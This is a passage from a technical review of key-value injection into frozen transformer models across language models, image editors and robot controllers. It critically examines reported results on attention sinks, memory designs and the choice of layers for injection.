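Pustovit attributes the failure of key edits to rotary encoding and concludes that it makes keys unsuitable for arithmetic. Rotary encoding rotates pairs of numbers in each key by angles that depend on the key's position. Cached keys already include this rotation, so subtracting one from another mixes a difference in content with a difference in position. For example, if a pair rotates by one radian per position, two keys with identical content three positions apart differ in that pair by almost twice its length. Values are not rotated, so the difference between two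 values reflects only content.

Cache steering should have the same problem, because its prompts with reasoning are longer than those without, so their last tokens sit at later positions. Its key edits may have been harmless because they were small and changed only one token. The odds of attending to a token change exponentially with the size of a key edit, whereas the effect of a value edit is proportional to its size. If a full-strength key edit raised a token's score by 8, it would multiply the odds of attending to that token by about 3,000. The same edit at a strength of 0.3 would multiply them by about 11. Pustovit used full strength and seems to have edited the whole cache.

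Multiplication avoids the rotation problem. Multiplying a key by 100 gives the same result before or after rotation, so the scaled key still carries the correct position. Kang and Kim's result is therefore consistent with Pustovit's and rules out only the broader conclusion that keys cannot be edited in models with rotary encoding. Their check on each word also protects against the kind of collapse that Pustovit saw, so their success does not show that scaling keys is safe without that check.

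It is still unclear whether rotation or the strength of the edit caused Pustovit's failure. Liu and colleagues store their keys before rotation, which shows that injected keys can work without being tied to their original positions, but they add whole key-value pairs rather than doing arithmetic on existing ones. An experiment could settle the question by removing the rotation from both sets of keys, subtracting them, and rotating the difference to match the position of the token that receives it. If answers then stayed coherent at full strength, rotation caused the failure; if not, the exponential effect of key edits would be the more likely cause.

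## Does the method work in image generators and robot controllers?

Injected keys and values also change what frozen image generators and robot controllers do. In an image editor, they can preserve the appearance of an existing picture, and in a robot, they can supply information from earlier camera frames. The size of the benefit is less certain, because copying the original picture raises the usual image scores, and the main robot study did not test whether the model needs the correct earlier frames.

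### From noise to picture

A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and running the same network for many steps, often 20 to 50, each of which removes some of the noise. The network divides the picture into patches, which attend to each other much as words do in a language model, but without a causal mask. An injection is made at a particular step as well as a particular layer. The network computes new keys and values at each step, so an injection affects later steps only by changing the partly finished picture.

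An influential early method is MasaCtrl, which changes what a subject is doing while keeping its appearance, for instance by making a sitting dog run. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *MasaCtrl*, run the image generator Stable Diffusion twice, once with the original prompt and once with the new one. In the second run, the self-attention layers keep their own queries but take their keys and values from the same layer and step of the first run:

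output = Attention(Q, K_source, V_source), after step 4 and above layer 10

The queries reflect the new pose, and the source picture's values supply the colours and textures. In these layers the injected mass is 1, so a head can only average values from the source picture. This explains one of the paper's failures, in which a prompt for a person to clap produced a malformed palm because the source picture did not show a palm.

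Injecting at every step and layer produces a near copy of the source image. *Supplementary Materials for MasaCtrl* (2023) shows that starting before step 4 of 50 has a similar effect, while starting after step 25 gives the new pose but loses the source's appearance. Cao and colleagues explain that the layout forms in the first few steps, so injecting that early imposes the old layout. They support their claims about steps and layers with example pictures, not scores.

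### Blending within one run

Some newer editors take the source picture as an input. In Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, a transformer with 60 layers, 4,096 patches of the new picture and 4,096 patches of the source share the same attention layers. The model can thus read the source without any injection. Li and Ye (2026), in *AttnRouter*, strengthen the source's influence with KVInject, which blends the key and value of each new patch with those of the source patch in the same place:

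K_new → αK_source + (1 − α)K_new

V_new → αV_source + (1 − α)V_new

They tested it on 100 edits and measured how well each result matched the instruction and how closely it resembled the source. Their overall score is the average of the two:

| Layers | α | Match to instruction | Similarity to source | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No injection | 0 | 0.219 | 0.557 | 0.388 |
| 30–45 | 0.3 | 0.220 | 0.585 | 0.403 |
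| 30–45 | 0.5 | 0.222 | 0.573 | 0.397 |
| 30–45 | 0.7 | 0.228 | 0.438 | 0.333 |
| 15–30 | 0.3 | 0.219 | 0.565 | 0.392 |
| 0–15 | 0.3 | 0.223 | 0.754 | 0.489 |
| 45–60 | 0.3 | 0.204 | 0.811 | 0.507 |

Li and Ye recommend layers 30 to 45 with α between 0.3 and 0.5. The early and late layers have the highest averages of source similarity and instruction match, but Li and Ye found that they produced near copies of the source without the requested edit. The average doesn't reveal this failure because an exact copy has a source similarity of 1, so even with an instruction match of only 0.2 it would average 0.6, more than anything in the table. Layers 0 to 15 also score slightly higher than the recommended setting on instruction match alone, so only visual inspection supports choosing the middle layers.

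Nearly all of the gain at the recommended setting also comes from closer resemblance to the source. Li and Ye acknowledge that a sceptic could say the method makes the model more conservative rather than better at editing.

Injecting only during the first 7 of 28 steps gave 96% of the gain, and injecting only during any later group of seven gave almost none. MasaCtrl, by contrast, has to avoid the first steps because its edits require a new layout, while KVInject's score improves when the original layout is kept. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) also finds that layout forms early, and replaces attention patterns only in the first 20% of steps. *When Text-to-Image Helps Editing* (2026) finds that attention to the source in another editor generally falls as the steps proceed, although it stays high for some local edits.

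MasaCtrl lowered the Qwen editor's average score by 31%. Li and Ye attribute this to the neutral prompt in the source run, which produces keys and values unrelated to the requested edit. But MasaCtrl also replaces keys and values completely, and KVInject did badly at α = 0.7, so the strength of the injection may be part of the problem.

### Different settings for different edits

The best α depended on the kind of edit. It was 0.3 for replacing objects, changing their attributes and changing backgrounds, and 0.5 for removing objects and changing style. Adding an object worked best with no injection, because the source's keys and values bias the result toward what is already in the picture.

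AttnRouter chooses a setting based on the type of edit. It averaged 0.413, compared with 0.403 for the best single setting. It still averaged 0.411 with an automatic classifier that identified the type correctly only 55% of the time, because most of the errors confused types that share a setting.

Li and Ye appear to have chosen the settings on the same 100 edits they used for scoring. Picking the best setting for each group of 16 or 17 edits can never give a lower score than using one setting for all, even if the differences are noise. Style edits gained the most, at 24%, but Li and Ye noticed that some kept too much of the original brushwork, which raises the score.

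*FreeFlux* (2025) also recommends different injection strategies for different edits. *Inject Where It Matters* (Goncharova, Ivanova and Alanov, 2026) supports this and casts doubt on there being one best set of layers. They used reinforcement learning to choose 9 of the 57 layers in the FLUX.1 image generator. When they rewarded only similarity to the source or only agreement with the prompt, the two chosen sets had no layer in common. When they rewarded both, the chosen set scored 3.581 on 60 held-out edits, compared with an average of 3.578 for random sets, and 20 of the 50 random sets beat it. They inject whole layer outputs instead of keys and values, so their result does not transfer directly. But AttnRouter's choice of layers has not passed a comparison with random sets of the same size.

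### Keys as a coarse control, values as a fine one

Attention edits can also adjust how strongly an editor preserves the source without adding any content. Li (2026), in *Dual-Channel Attention Guidance for Training-Free Image Editing Control in Diffusion Transformers*, takes the average key and value over all image patches in a layer and scales each patch's difference from that average:

Kᵢ → K_mean + δₖ(Kᵢ − K_mean)

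Vᵢ → V_mean + δᵥ(Vᵢ − V_mean)

A δₖ above 1 widens the gaps between attention scores, which the softmax then exponentiates. The key scale therefore has an exponential effect, while the value scale has only a proportional one, as with edits in language models.

Li tested this with Qwen-Image-Edit on 700 edits, using LPIPS, a measure of visible difference from the source:

| Key scale δₖ | Value scale δᵥ | LPIPS |
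|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.3523 |
| 1.10 | 1.00 | 0.2588 |
| 1.10 | 1.15 | 0.2542 |
| 1.10 | 1.20 | 0.2546 |
| 1.15 | 1.00 | 0.1991 |
| 1.20 | 1.00 | 0.1398 |

Keys are clearly the stronger control. Raising the key scale from 1.10 to 1.15 lowered LPIPS 13 times as much as raising the value scale from 1 to 1.15. It is less clear whether the value scale helps. By interpolation, a key scale of about 1.104 alone would match the best combined result in that group. Adjusting values is therefore worthwhile only if it gives better edits at the same LPIPS, and Li reports no scores for how well the pictures follow their instructions. With a key scale of 1.15, raising the value scale made LPIPS 11% worse for edits that add an object.

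Values matter more when the edit replaces vectors instead of scaling them. *ConsistEdit* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) copied queries, keys or values from the source into the regions of 80 pictures that were supposed to stay the same. The match, measured in decibels (higher is better), was 24.3 when copying queries and keys, 38.0 when copying values, and 38.9 when copying all three. Copying only queries and keys preserved the structure but let the colours shift. In example pictures, copying them at every layer preserved structure better than copying them only in the last half of the layers. That seems to conflict with Li and Ye's preference for a middle band, but Yin and colleagues used a different model, also copied queries, and wanted to keep the source's structure.

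### A robot's memory of earlier frames

Many robot controllers are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They often process only the current frame, so they can lose track of what they have already done. TempoFit, by Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), gives such a model a memory without training. At selected middle layers, it stores the keys and values of the last eight frames before rotary encoding. For each token i in the current frame, it compares the token's key with every stored key j:

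aᵢⱼ = kᵢ·kⱼ / √d − βmS(t − τⱼ)

The last term penalises age. Here t is the current time, τⱼ is the time of the stored frame, S is the number of tokens per frame, m is a fixed number for each head, and β sets the overall strength. A softmax over these scores gives weights wᵢⱼ, which TempoFit uses to average the stored keys and values:

k_past = Σⱼ wᵢⱼkⱼ

v_past = Σⱼ wᵢⱼvⱼ

It then adds the result to the current key and restores the original length, and does the same for the value:

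kᵢ → (kᵢ + k_past) × |kᵢ| / |kᵢ + k_past|

If the current key is (3, 0) and the retrieved key is (0, 4), their sum is (3, 4), which has length 5. Scaling the sum back to the current key's length of 3 gives (1.8, 2.4). The history can therefore change a key's direction a lot, but not its length. If the retrieved key equals the current one, the key doesn't change.

Without the length rule, identical frames would double every key and value. Doubling the keys would double every attention score, so two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 would then have scores of 4 and 2. Their weights would change from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.88 and 0.12, although nothing in the scene had changed.

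Sun and colleagues tested TempoFit on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten simulated tasks with several stages each. The controller was π0.5, from the company Physical Intelligence, and each condition had 500 trials:

| Condition | Success |
|---|---|
| No memory | 92.6% |
| Full TempoFit | 96.6% |
| No age penalty | 93.8% |
| No length restoration | 90.2% |
| Retrieval with queries instead of keys | 93.3% |
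| Memory at all layers (0–17) | 74.2% |
| Memory at layers 0–8 | 89.4% |
| Memory at layers 9–17 | 59.8% |
| History appended as extra pairs | 0.8% |
| 4 stored frames | 95.2% |
| 32 stored frames | 95.2% |

TempoFit also adds little delay. With eight frames of history, it took 74.4 milliseconds per decision, compared with 71.2 without memory and 176.3 when the model processed all eight frames as input.

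### Does the robot use its history?

The controls show that where and how the information is written matter a great deal. With 500 trials, chance typically moves a result by about one percentage point, far less than the drops from writing to the wrong layers or appending pairs. The smaller differences, such as those between 92.6%, 93.3% and 93.8%, could be noise.

The layer test does not show why the middle layers work. The comparison changes both the depth and the number of layers, and Sun and colleagues don't say which layers they chose or how many. The number of layers alone can't explain the results, because memory at layers 9 to 17 did worse than memory at all eighteen. The paper also calls layers 0 to 8 the "top" layers, the reverse of the usual numbering, which leaves some doubt about which half is nearer the input.

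The 0.8% success rate for appended pairs (4 of 500) is also hard to interpret. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the change in the softmax, but diluting the attention should not do so much damage by itself. If the retrieved pairs were copies of the current ones, they would take half the attention but supply the same values, so the output would not change. Real frames differ, but usually only slightly from one moment to the next. The low success rate may instead come from how the test handled positions or attention masks, so it is weak evidence against appending pairs in general.

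Most of the overall gain came from one task, putting both pots on the stove, where success rose from 58% to 84%. That is 26 of the 42 points gained across the ten tasks. The same task improved by 22 points with a second controller, QwenGR00T, whose average rose from 90.8% to 94.4%. But its success rate fell by 8 points on one task and 10 on another.

The gains elsewhere are small. On CALVIN, where a robot receives five instructions in a row, the average number completed rose from 3.78 to 3.84 in one setting and from 3.83 to 3.87 in another. On three tasks with a real robot arm, success rates rose from 57.1% to 66.7%, 81.0% to 85.7%, and 66.7% to 81.0%. The paper reports 20 trials per task, but these percentages match 21 trials, which would mean two, one and three more successes.

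None of these tests gives the robot the wrong history. TempoFit might help because earlier frames show which stage of the task the robot has reached, or because averaging similar frames reduces errors in the model's reading of the current frame. The age penalty makes the second explanation plausible. If a frame has 512 tokens and β is 1, each step of age lowers a stored key's score by 256 in a head with m = 1/2, and by 2 in a head with m = 1/256. The first head would in effect use only the newest stored frame. Supplying keys and values from a different attempt at the same task would help distinguish the two explanations.

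LIBERO-Long is also an easy test of memory, since π0.5 succeeds 92.6% of the time without memory. *MIKASA-Robo-VLA* (2026) is a benchmark whose tasks depend on remembering colours, shapes or earlier movements. A version of π0.5 without history succeeded in 0% to 50% of its trials, depending on the task. Some later memory systems rely on training instead of fixed rules. *STVLA* (2026) reads past frames through cross-attention and a learned gate, and *NativeMEM* (2026) trains a network to compress the history, then fine-tunes the controller to use it.

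## Why do frozen models ignore injected pairs or break down, and what keeps them stable?

An injected pair can fail because no query matches its key, because it takes attention that the prompt needs, or because later layers can't use its value. Rearranging the mixture formula separates these cases. When a pair enters a head's own softmax, the head's output changes by

output − o = −λo + λū

The first term is the part of the prompt's contribution that the head loses, and the second is the content it gains.

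If the model ignores the pair, λ is close to zero and deleting the pair changes almost nothing. If the pair draws too much attention away from the prompt, λ is high for most queries, even on unrelated prompts, and setting the injected values to zero doesn't repair the damage because the −λo term remains. If the injected value causes the damage, λ can be modest, and setting the values to zero removes most of the damage.

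A value can do harm just by being too long. Each layer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before using it. If the stream has length 10 and a write adds a vector of length 90 at right angles to it, the original content shrinks to about a ninth of its usual size. The repetition loops in *Prometheus Mind* also seem to be caused by a value that is too strong. TempoFit's near-total failure with appended history might be due to crowding, but the paper reports no attention weights that would confirm this.

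### Attention sinks

Trained models already contain a key-value pair that takes much of the attention and contributes little. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, found that in a typical prompt, Llama 3.1 405B gives almost 80% of its attention to the first token, which is usually just a start-of-text marker. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites a 15-billion-parameter model that gives the first token 46.7% of its attention on average and 83% in one layer.

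*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) traces the pattern to a few early MLP layers, which write very large numbers into the residual streams of certain tokens. Rescaling turns these streams into nearly the same vector in every prompt, so their keys are nearly constant too. Many heads have learned queries that point towards those keys. The first token's keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens, according to *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024). Its keys therefore attract attention through their direction rather than their length.

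Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks stop a deep model from mixing its tokens together too much. When they changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", other tokens' vectors changed much more if the start-of-text marker was missing. A sink also lets a head contribute little when it has nothing to act on. One head in Gemma's first layer attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the first token has the shortest, so the head adds little when it finds no apostrophe.

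An appended pair has to compete with the sink for attention, and most of the attention it gains comes from the sink. If a head gives the sink 80% of its attention and the other tokens 20%, a pair that takes half the total (λ = 0.5) leaves them with 40% and 10%. The pair may take little attention from the other tokens, but it makes an idle head active.

### Writing into the sink

*SinkTrack* tried to use the attention that the sink receives to strengthen the prompt's influence on a model. Its first version replaced the first token's cached value with an average of the prompt's embeddings or, for a picture, of its image features, and the outputs became meaningless. The paper attributes this to disrupted attention patterns, but this version left the keys unchanged, so the damage had to start with the value.

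The sink's original value is short, which suggests more specifically that the new value may do damage by being too long. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to a sink whose value has length 0.1, and 10% to tokens whose values have length 1. The head's output then has a length of at most 0.19. If the new value has length 1, it alone contributes a vector of length 0.9, and the head adds that same vector to every token that uses the sink this way. The new value's direction may also be wrong, because it is an average taken from the model's input and the layer's value matrix has not processed it. Scaling the average to the length of the original value would show whether length or direction did the damage.

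A softer version blends the average f into the first token's residual stream at chosen layers:

h₀ → αh₀ + (1 − α)f

The layers above then compute the first token's keys and values with their own matrices. On M3CoT, a set of multi-step questions about pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 43.8% with a step-by-step prompt, 51.0% with blending at every layer and 60.0% with blending at every fifth layer.

The final method no longer needs α. At every fifth layer, the first token attends to the outside vectors instead of to itself:

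first token's attention output = Attention(q₀, K_f, V_f)

All other tokens attend to the original sequence. An early form used a single averaged vector for f. A softmax over one key gives that key a weight of 1 whatever the query, so this form could not select anything, although the paper calls it adaptive. The paper then used the full sequence of vectors, which makes selection possible, and the gains shrank less in long conversations.

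Attention to the first token barely changed, and Llama-3.1-8B still gave it 58% of its attention after generating 1,024 tokens. The method also raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on M3CoT from 44.1% with the step-by-step prompt to 66.9%. On SQuAD2.0, a reading test with some unanswerable questions, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 58.2% to 79.8%. But Llama scored 78.7% when asked to answer directly, so the method improved on the better prompt by only 1.1 points.

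A retest found much smaller benefits. Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, compared SinkTrack with the step-by-step prompt and with a method of their own. Theirs also changes the first token but uses no outside content. At one layer during prefill, it lets the first token attend to the whole prompt, which the causal mask normally prevents. Each score is an average over four benchmarks:

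| Model and input | Step-by-step prompt | SinkTrack | BOS Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, images | 72.62 | 73.86 | 74.27 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, images | 77.26 | 74.62 | 78.62 |
| Gemma-3-4B, images | 66.96 | 65.83 | 68.25 |
| Gemma-3-12B, images | 72.69 | 71.23 | 73.88 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, text | 56.20 | 57.26 | 60.86 |
| Gemma-3-12B, text | 68.03 | 69.19 | 70.78 |

SinkTrack lowered the average in three of six settings. On M3CoT, where it had gained almost 23 points with Qwen2.5-VL-7B in the original paper, it scored 62.7% against 63.0% for the prompt. The prompt's score was 19 points higher than in that paper, perhaps because Zhu and colleagues required a fixed answer format. If so, much of the original gain may have come from answers that were easier to score. The comparison favours BOS Summary, because Zhu and colleagues chose its layer separately for each model and benchmark but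 left SinkTrack at its published settings.

Their method also reduced attention to the first token, by 2 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 52 in Qwen3-VL-8B, yet both models improved. Evidently, a model can lose much of its attention sink without breaking down, at least when the first token's new content comes from the model's own attention.

### Shared attention or a separate branch

With a shared softmax, the head's output is (1 − λ)o + λū, as before. A separate branch computes its own weighted average c of the injected values and adds it through a gate g:

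output = o + gc

At g = 0 the output is exactly o, whatever the keys, values and query are. An appended pair with a value of zero still changes the output, to (1 − λ)o. Even if its key is also zero, the pair has a score of 0 and adds exp(0) = 1 to the softmax's denominator. In the earlier example of a head with two tokens, one such pair lowers the output from 0.731 to 0.665, and 64 of them lower it to 0.100. This arithmetic contradicts the claim in Jeong's encoder–decoder study that appended memory causes no harm at the start of training if its projection starts at zero.

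A gate can also work inside a shared softmax. Adding ln g to every injected score gives

λ = gZ′ / (Z + gZ′)

which falls to zero as g does. KBLaM's correction for large collections, ln(100/M), has the same form with a fixed gate of 100/M.

Flamingo, a 2022 DeepMind model for images and text, helped to popularise gates that start at zero. It inserted new attention layers into a frozen language model and multiplied their output by tanh(a), where a starts at 0. In 2023, LLaMA-Adapter used learned prompt vectors to teach a frozen LLaMA model to follow instructions. It gave these vectors their own softmax and scaled the result by a gate that also started at zero. One of Jeong's designs follows Flamingo, and Draft-KV's gates start at zero too.

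A gate that starts at zero can still learn. The derivative of the output with respect to g is c, so the first training step can open the gate as long as c isn't zero. The branch's own weights get no training signal until the gate opens, because g multiplies their gradient. If the injected values also started at zero, neither the gate nor the values would ever change.

One weakness of a separate branch is that its attention weights add up to one even when none of the injected pairs is relevant. A gate with a single learned value can't close for some tokens and open for others. In a shared softmax, an irrelevant pair can get little weight when the prompt's tokens score higher.

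### Six memory designs on GPT-2

Jeong's decoder-only study compares both routes in one frozen model, the 124-million-parameter GPT-2. At the smaller capacity, most designs have a bank of 64 memory vectors. Jeong trained an adapter for each design, then tested it on LoCoMo's long conversations. The retention score measures how much answers worsen when the memory is removed, using F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. The table gives the lowest score across several ages of evidence:

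| Design | How the model reads memory | How new turns enter memory | Small memory | Ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | Shared softmax | Blended into the whole bank | 0.02% | 9.20% |
| KV extension | Shared softmax | Blended, separately at each layer | 0.00% | 9.69% |
| Slots | Shared softmax | Written to the 8 best-matching slots of 64 | 7.08% | 9.66% |
| Associative | Shared softmax, after a lookup | Added to a matrix of associations | 9.23% | 10.32% |
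| Inserted attention | Separate branch, one gate per layer | Blended into the whole bank | 9.02% | 9.88% |
| Gated branch | Separate branch, gate depends on content | Blended into the whole bank | 0.09% | 7.62% |

Two of the three designs that worked at the smaller capacity use shared attention, so sharing the softmax doesn't explain the failures. Jeong attributes them to weaker ways of injecting memory. But the slot design, which worked, reads its memory through the same kind of appended pairs as the two shared designs that failed, so it probably worked because of how it writes. At every turn, blending multiplies everything in the bank by 0.95 and adds new content to all 64 vectors, while the slot design leaves 56 of them unchanged. Writing can't explain the other failure, because the two designs with separate branches write in the same way and differ mainly in their gates.

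The number of appended pairs doesn't explain the failures either. With the larger memory, the prefix and KV-extension designs append 640 pairs instead of 64, and they work much better.

Jeong counts any negative change as zero, so a retention score near zero could mean either that the model ignored the memory or that the memory damaged its answers. A second measure, taken after 30 sessions, suggests damage. GPT-2 without memory scored 5.57, the three successful designs scored 7.34 to 9.71, and the three failures scored 0.00, 0.00 and 0.17. Jeong defines this measure as improvement over the model without memory, but that model would then score zero, so the figures are probably plain F1 scores. If so, the failed designs ruined answers that GPT-2 could otherwise give. One of them was the gated branch, so starting with the gate almost closed doesn't guarantee that the model's answers will remain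 intact after training.

Counting negative changes as zero also inflates the successes. If memory improves one answer by 0.2 and worsens another by 0.2, the average change is zero but the retention score is 10%. The results for old evidence are also suspicious. A decay of 0.95 per turn leaves about two millionths of the original content after 256 turns of blending, yet the inserted-attention design scored 9.0% on evidence at least that old. Later turns may have repeated some facts, but the memory may also have changed answers without recalling the evidence. Giving each question the memory of a different conversation would measure the pairing gain and help distinguish these explanations.

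GPT-2 dates from 2019 and answers few of these questions with or without memory. Jeong also trained each design with only one random seed. The encoder–decoder study found a similar pattern in Flan-T5-XL, a 3-billion-parameter model, where three designs collapsed at the smaller capacity and all six recalled something at the larger one. The pattern is therefore less likely to be specific to GPT-2, but both studies use the same dataset and closely related scores. They support testing how a memory is written as well as how it is read, but they don't establish which design would work best in a current model.

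### Injection at selected middle layers

*ActiveMem* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains with a memory for agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps. The system stores past steps as a tree of vectors. A small controller finds the branch that best matches the current step and turns it into a memory prefix of 2, 4 or 8 vectors. According to the appendix, this prefix enters the key-value cache at selected intermediate layers, with the same vectors serving as keys and values, but the main text places it before the input embeddings. The paper doesn't name the layers or compare different choices of layers.

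With Qwen3-8B, success on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, rose from 58.9% to 95.6%, but only to 89.0% without the injected vectors. Removing the vectors lowered scores by an average of 5.4 points across eight benchmarks, with the largest drop, 8.8 points, on the GSM8K mathematics problems.

The rest of the gain is hard to credit to injection. If the language model is frozen and the controller affects its answers only through the injected vectors, removing those vectors should return the model to about 58.9% on ALFWorld. The paper's training settings list LoRA updates to query and value matrices. The controller is a small MLP with no such matrices, so training may have changed the language model itself. ActiveMem's results therefore can't show that middle layers are a stable place to inject, or that the method works with a fully frozen model.

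### Checks for a new design

Researchers can start by recording the injected mass at every layer and head, for relevant and unrelated prompts. They can compare it with the share that the pairs would get if all scores were equal, which is 6.4% for 64 pairs and a 936-token prompt. If the mass is near zero everywhere on relevant prompts, the model is ignoring the pairs. Mass far above the equal-score share on unrelated prompts is a warning of crowding. High mass doesn't prove that the model uses the content, since the empty slots in *The Gate Always Closes* also attracted attention.

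Injected keys and values should be close in length to those of ordinary tokens at the same layer and head. The sink is a poor reference because its vectors are unusually short. Even a vector of normal length may point in an unusable direction. A change in length also doesn't show that a vector carries information, although *SinkTrack* treats it as a sign of this. Zhu and colleagues used a better test, checking whether the first token's vector could identify which of 500 prompts had produced it. At the best layers, it did so 68% of the time in one model and 97% in another, compared with 0.2% by chance.

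Researchers can measure how much the injected pairs affect unrelated prompts by running each prompt with and without them and computing the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities. When the pairs share a softmax with the original tokens, repeating the test with the injected values set to zero shows how much of the change comes from attention lost to the pairs. When the pairs have a separate gated branch, closing every gate should restore the original probabilities, apart from rounding. If it doesn't, the code is changing something besides the branch.

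## Which layers should receive the injection?

Most studies that compared depths got their best results from the middle layers and poor results from the top ones. But a few systems inject successfully near the top, so the best depth seems to depend on what the injected vectors contain. These comparisons rarely isolate the effect of depth, because the injection strength or the number of layers injected often changes with it.

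### What happens at each depth

Two older studies traced how models answer simple factual prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) tested a 48-layer GPT-2 and the 28-layer GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts that each model completed correctly. Its method, attention knockout, sets chosen attention scores to minus infinity so that the last token can't attend to certain earlier tokens. The study blocked attention in nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, which makes it harder for the same information to get through at a nearby layer.

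Blocking the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked at lower layers. The last token therefore seems to take in the relation first and then read the answer from the subject. Before that, early MLP layers add facts about the subject to its vector. When Geva and colleagues cancelled the output of those layers in GPT-2, the share of related words they could read from the vector fell by about 88%.

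Another of their tests is closer to KV injection. They gave the attention heads in higher layers an early version of the subject's vector, which changed the keys and values those heads read. The attention layers then produced the answer up to 50% less often. So a higher layer needs keys and values computed from a well-processed vector rather than from a word's raw embedding.

In *Attend First, Consolidate Later*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2024) tested three 32-layer models (Llama2-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-6B). While a model processed "What is the capital of Italy?", they replaced the vector for "Italy" at one layer with the vector for "France" from the same layer of another prompt. Each model had a clear transition layer, and replacing the vector changed the answer from Rome to Paris only before that layer. Replacements in the top third of the layers had no effect.

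A swap at layer 20 also changes the word's keys and values at every layer above 20. The "Rome" answers therefore show that the model had already picked up the country from lower layers and that "France" in the higher layers couldn't override it, but they don't show exactly at which layers the model picked it up.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also tested how much the upper layers need earlier tokens. On questions about capitals, they could replace every earlier token's vector with a random one of the same length in roughly the top 30% of the layers without lowering accuracy. They could also freeze the earlier tokens about halfway up, so that all higher layers read the same vectors. On capitals, SQuAD and news summaries, skipping attention entirely in the upper layers had about the same effect as using random vectors. But the results varied by model. On SQuAD, Llama2-7B performed just as well when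 attention stopped at layer 27, while Mistral kept its performance only with freezing, and only from layer 30.

Arithmetic was an exception. The accuracy of Llemma-7B, a model trained for mathematics, fell to chance on sums such as 1 + 2 when it skipped attention in the upper layers. Ben-Artzy and Schwartz suggest that the model needs every number until the end. But random vectors in the top 10% of the layers did not lower accuracy on the same sums, so the model no longer needed the numbers there. Skipping attention probably hurt accuracy in another way, since it also removes what heads add when they attend to the current token.

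Both studies used older models, dating from 2019 to 2023. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated part of this work on 17 models in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*. They added noise to the subject, then restored one layer's original output at a time to see which layers brought the answer back. In GPT and Llama models, early MLP layers mattered most, as before. In Qwen models, including one trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, early attention layers mattered more. The evidence for Qwen is less direct, because re-corrupting those attention outputs barely reduced the recovery, and their importance showed only when the outputs of five layers were cancelled at once. The results suggest that Qwen models rely more on attention to assemble facts about a subject, but still do so in early layers. The experiments didn't test when later tokens read those facts.

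Results from newer models give some support to the later step. In *KVComm*, Shi, Chiesa and colleagues (2025) ran a passage through one copy of a model, took the vectors of all the passage's tokens from one layer, and placed them before the question at a chosen layer of a second copy. On HotpotQA with Llama-3.1-8B, this helped when the vectors were both taken from and inserted at early layers, but performance dropped sharply when they were inserted at later layers. Results were similar with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B.

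### Steering a third of the layers at a time

The clearest layer sweep for edits to a cache comes from Pustovit, who shifted cached values to make models write defensive code. The edit used the same strength whichever layers it changed, 2.0 on Qwen3-8B and 1.5 on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Layers edited | Qwen3-8B score | Llama-3.1-8B score | Layers edited in Qwen | Layers edited in Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
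| None | 0.60 | 1.47 | 0 | 0 |
| Early third | 1.20 | 1.33 | 11 | 10 |
| Middle third | 1.93 | 2.27 | 12 | 11 |
| Late third | 0.67 | 1.47 | 13 | 11 |
| All | 1.93 | 2.47 | 36 | 32 |

On Qwen, editing the middle third of the layers worked as well as editing every layer. On Llama, Pustovit credits the middle third with 92% of the effect, but that figure is the middle-third score divided by the all-layer score, and both include the 1.47 points Llama scored without steering. Editing every layer raised Llama's score by 1.00 point, and editing only the middle third raised it by 0.80, or 80% as much.

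The failure of the late layers is the most convincing result. Each score is an average over 15 coding tasks, so the difference between 0.67 and 0.60 on Qwen is one extra defensive pattern across all the answers. Llama's score didn't change. The number of layers can't explain the failure, because Qwen's late third has the most layers.

The middle layers' advantage over the early layers is less certain on Qwen. The gap is 0.73, only slightly more than the 0.66 difference between two of Pustovit's tests of the same full edit. The middle layers also lead on Llama, by 0.94, which makes a real difference more likely.

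The main confound is the strength of the edit. Pustovit chose the best strength for editing all the layers at once, then used it for each third of the layers. An edit to fewer layers may need to be stronger. The same multiplier also makes a smaller change in layers where the good and bad examples have similar values, so a stronger edit to the late layers might have worked.

The gains from editing each third of the layers separately don't add up to the gain from editing every layer. On Qwen, the three separate gains were 0.60, 1.33 and 0.07, a total of 2.00, while editing all layers together gained 1.33. On Llama, the separate gains totaled 0.66, and the joint gain was 1.00. Testing each third and adding the results therefore can't identify the best combination of layers.

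### Choosing layers by attention

KVComm ranks individual layers instead of dividing the model into bands. A sender model processes a passage and passes its keys and values at selected layers to a receiver model, which is given only the question. The receiver appends them to its own keys and values at the same layers. The two models must be identical or fine-tuned from the same base, so the keys and values need no translation.

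To rank the layers, Shi and colleagues measure how much attention the question's tokens give to the passage at each layer, averaged over heads. This is the average injected mass λ. They rescale it so that the lowest layer gets 0 and the highest gets 1, then combine the result aₗ with a bell curve centred on the middle of the model:

scoreₗ = α aₗ + (1 − α) exp( −(l − L/2)² / (2 × 10²) )

Here l is the layer, L is the number of layers and α sets the balance. The system shares the layers with the highest scores. One example question was enough to choose them, and using up to 128 examples didn't improve the results.

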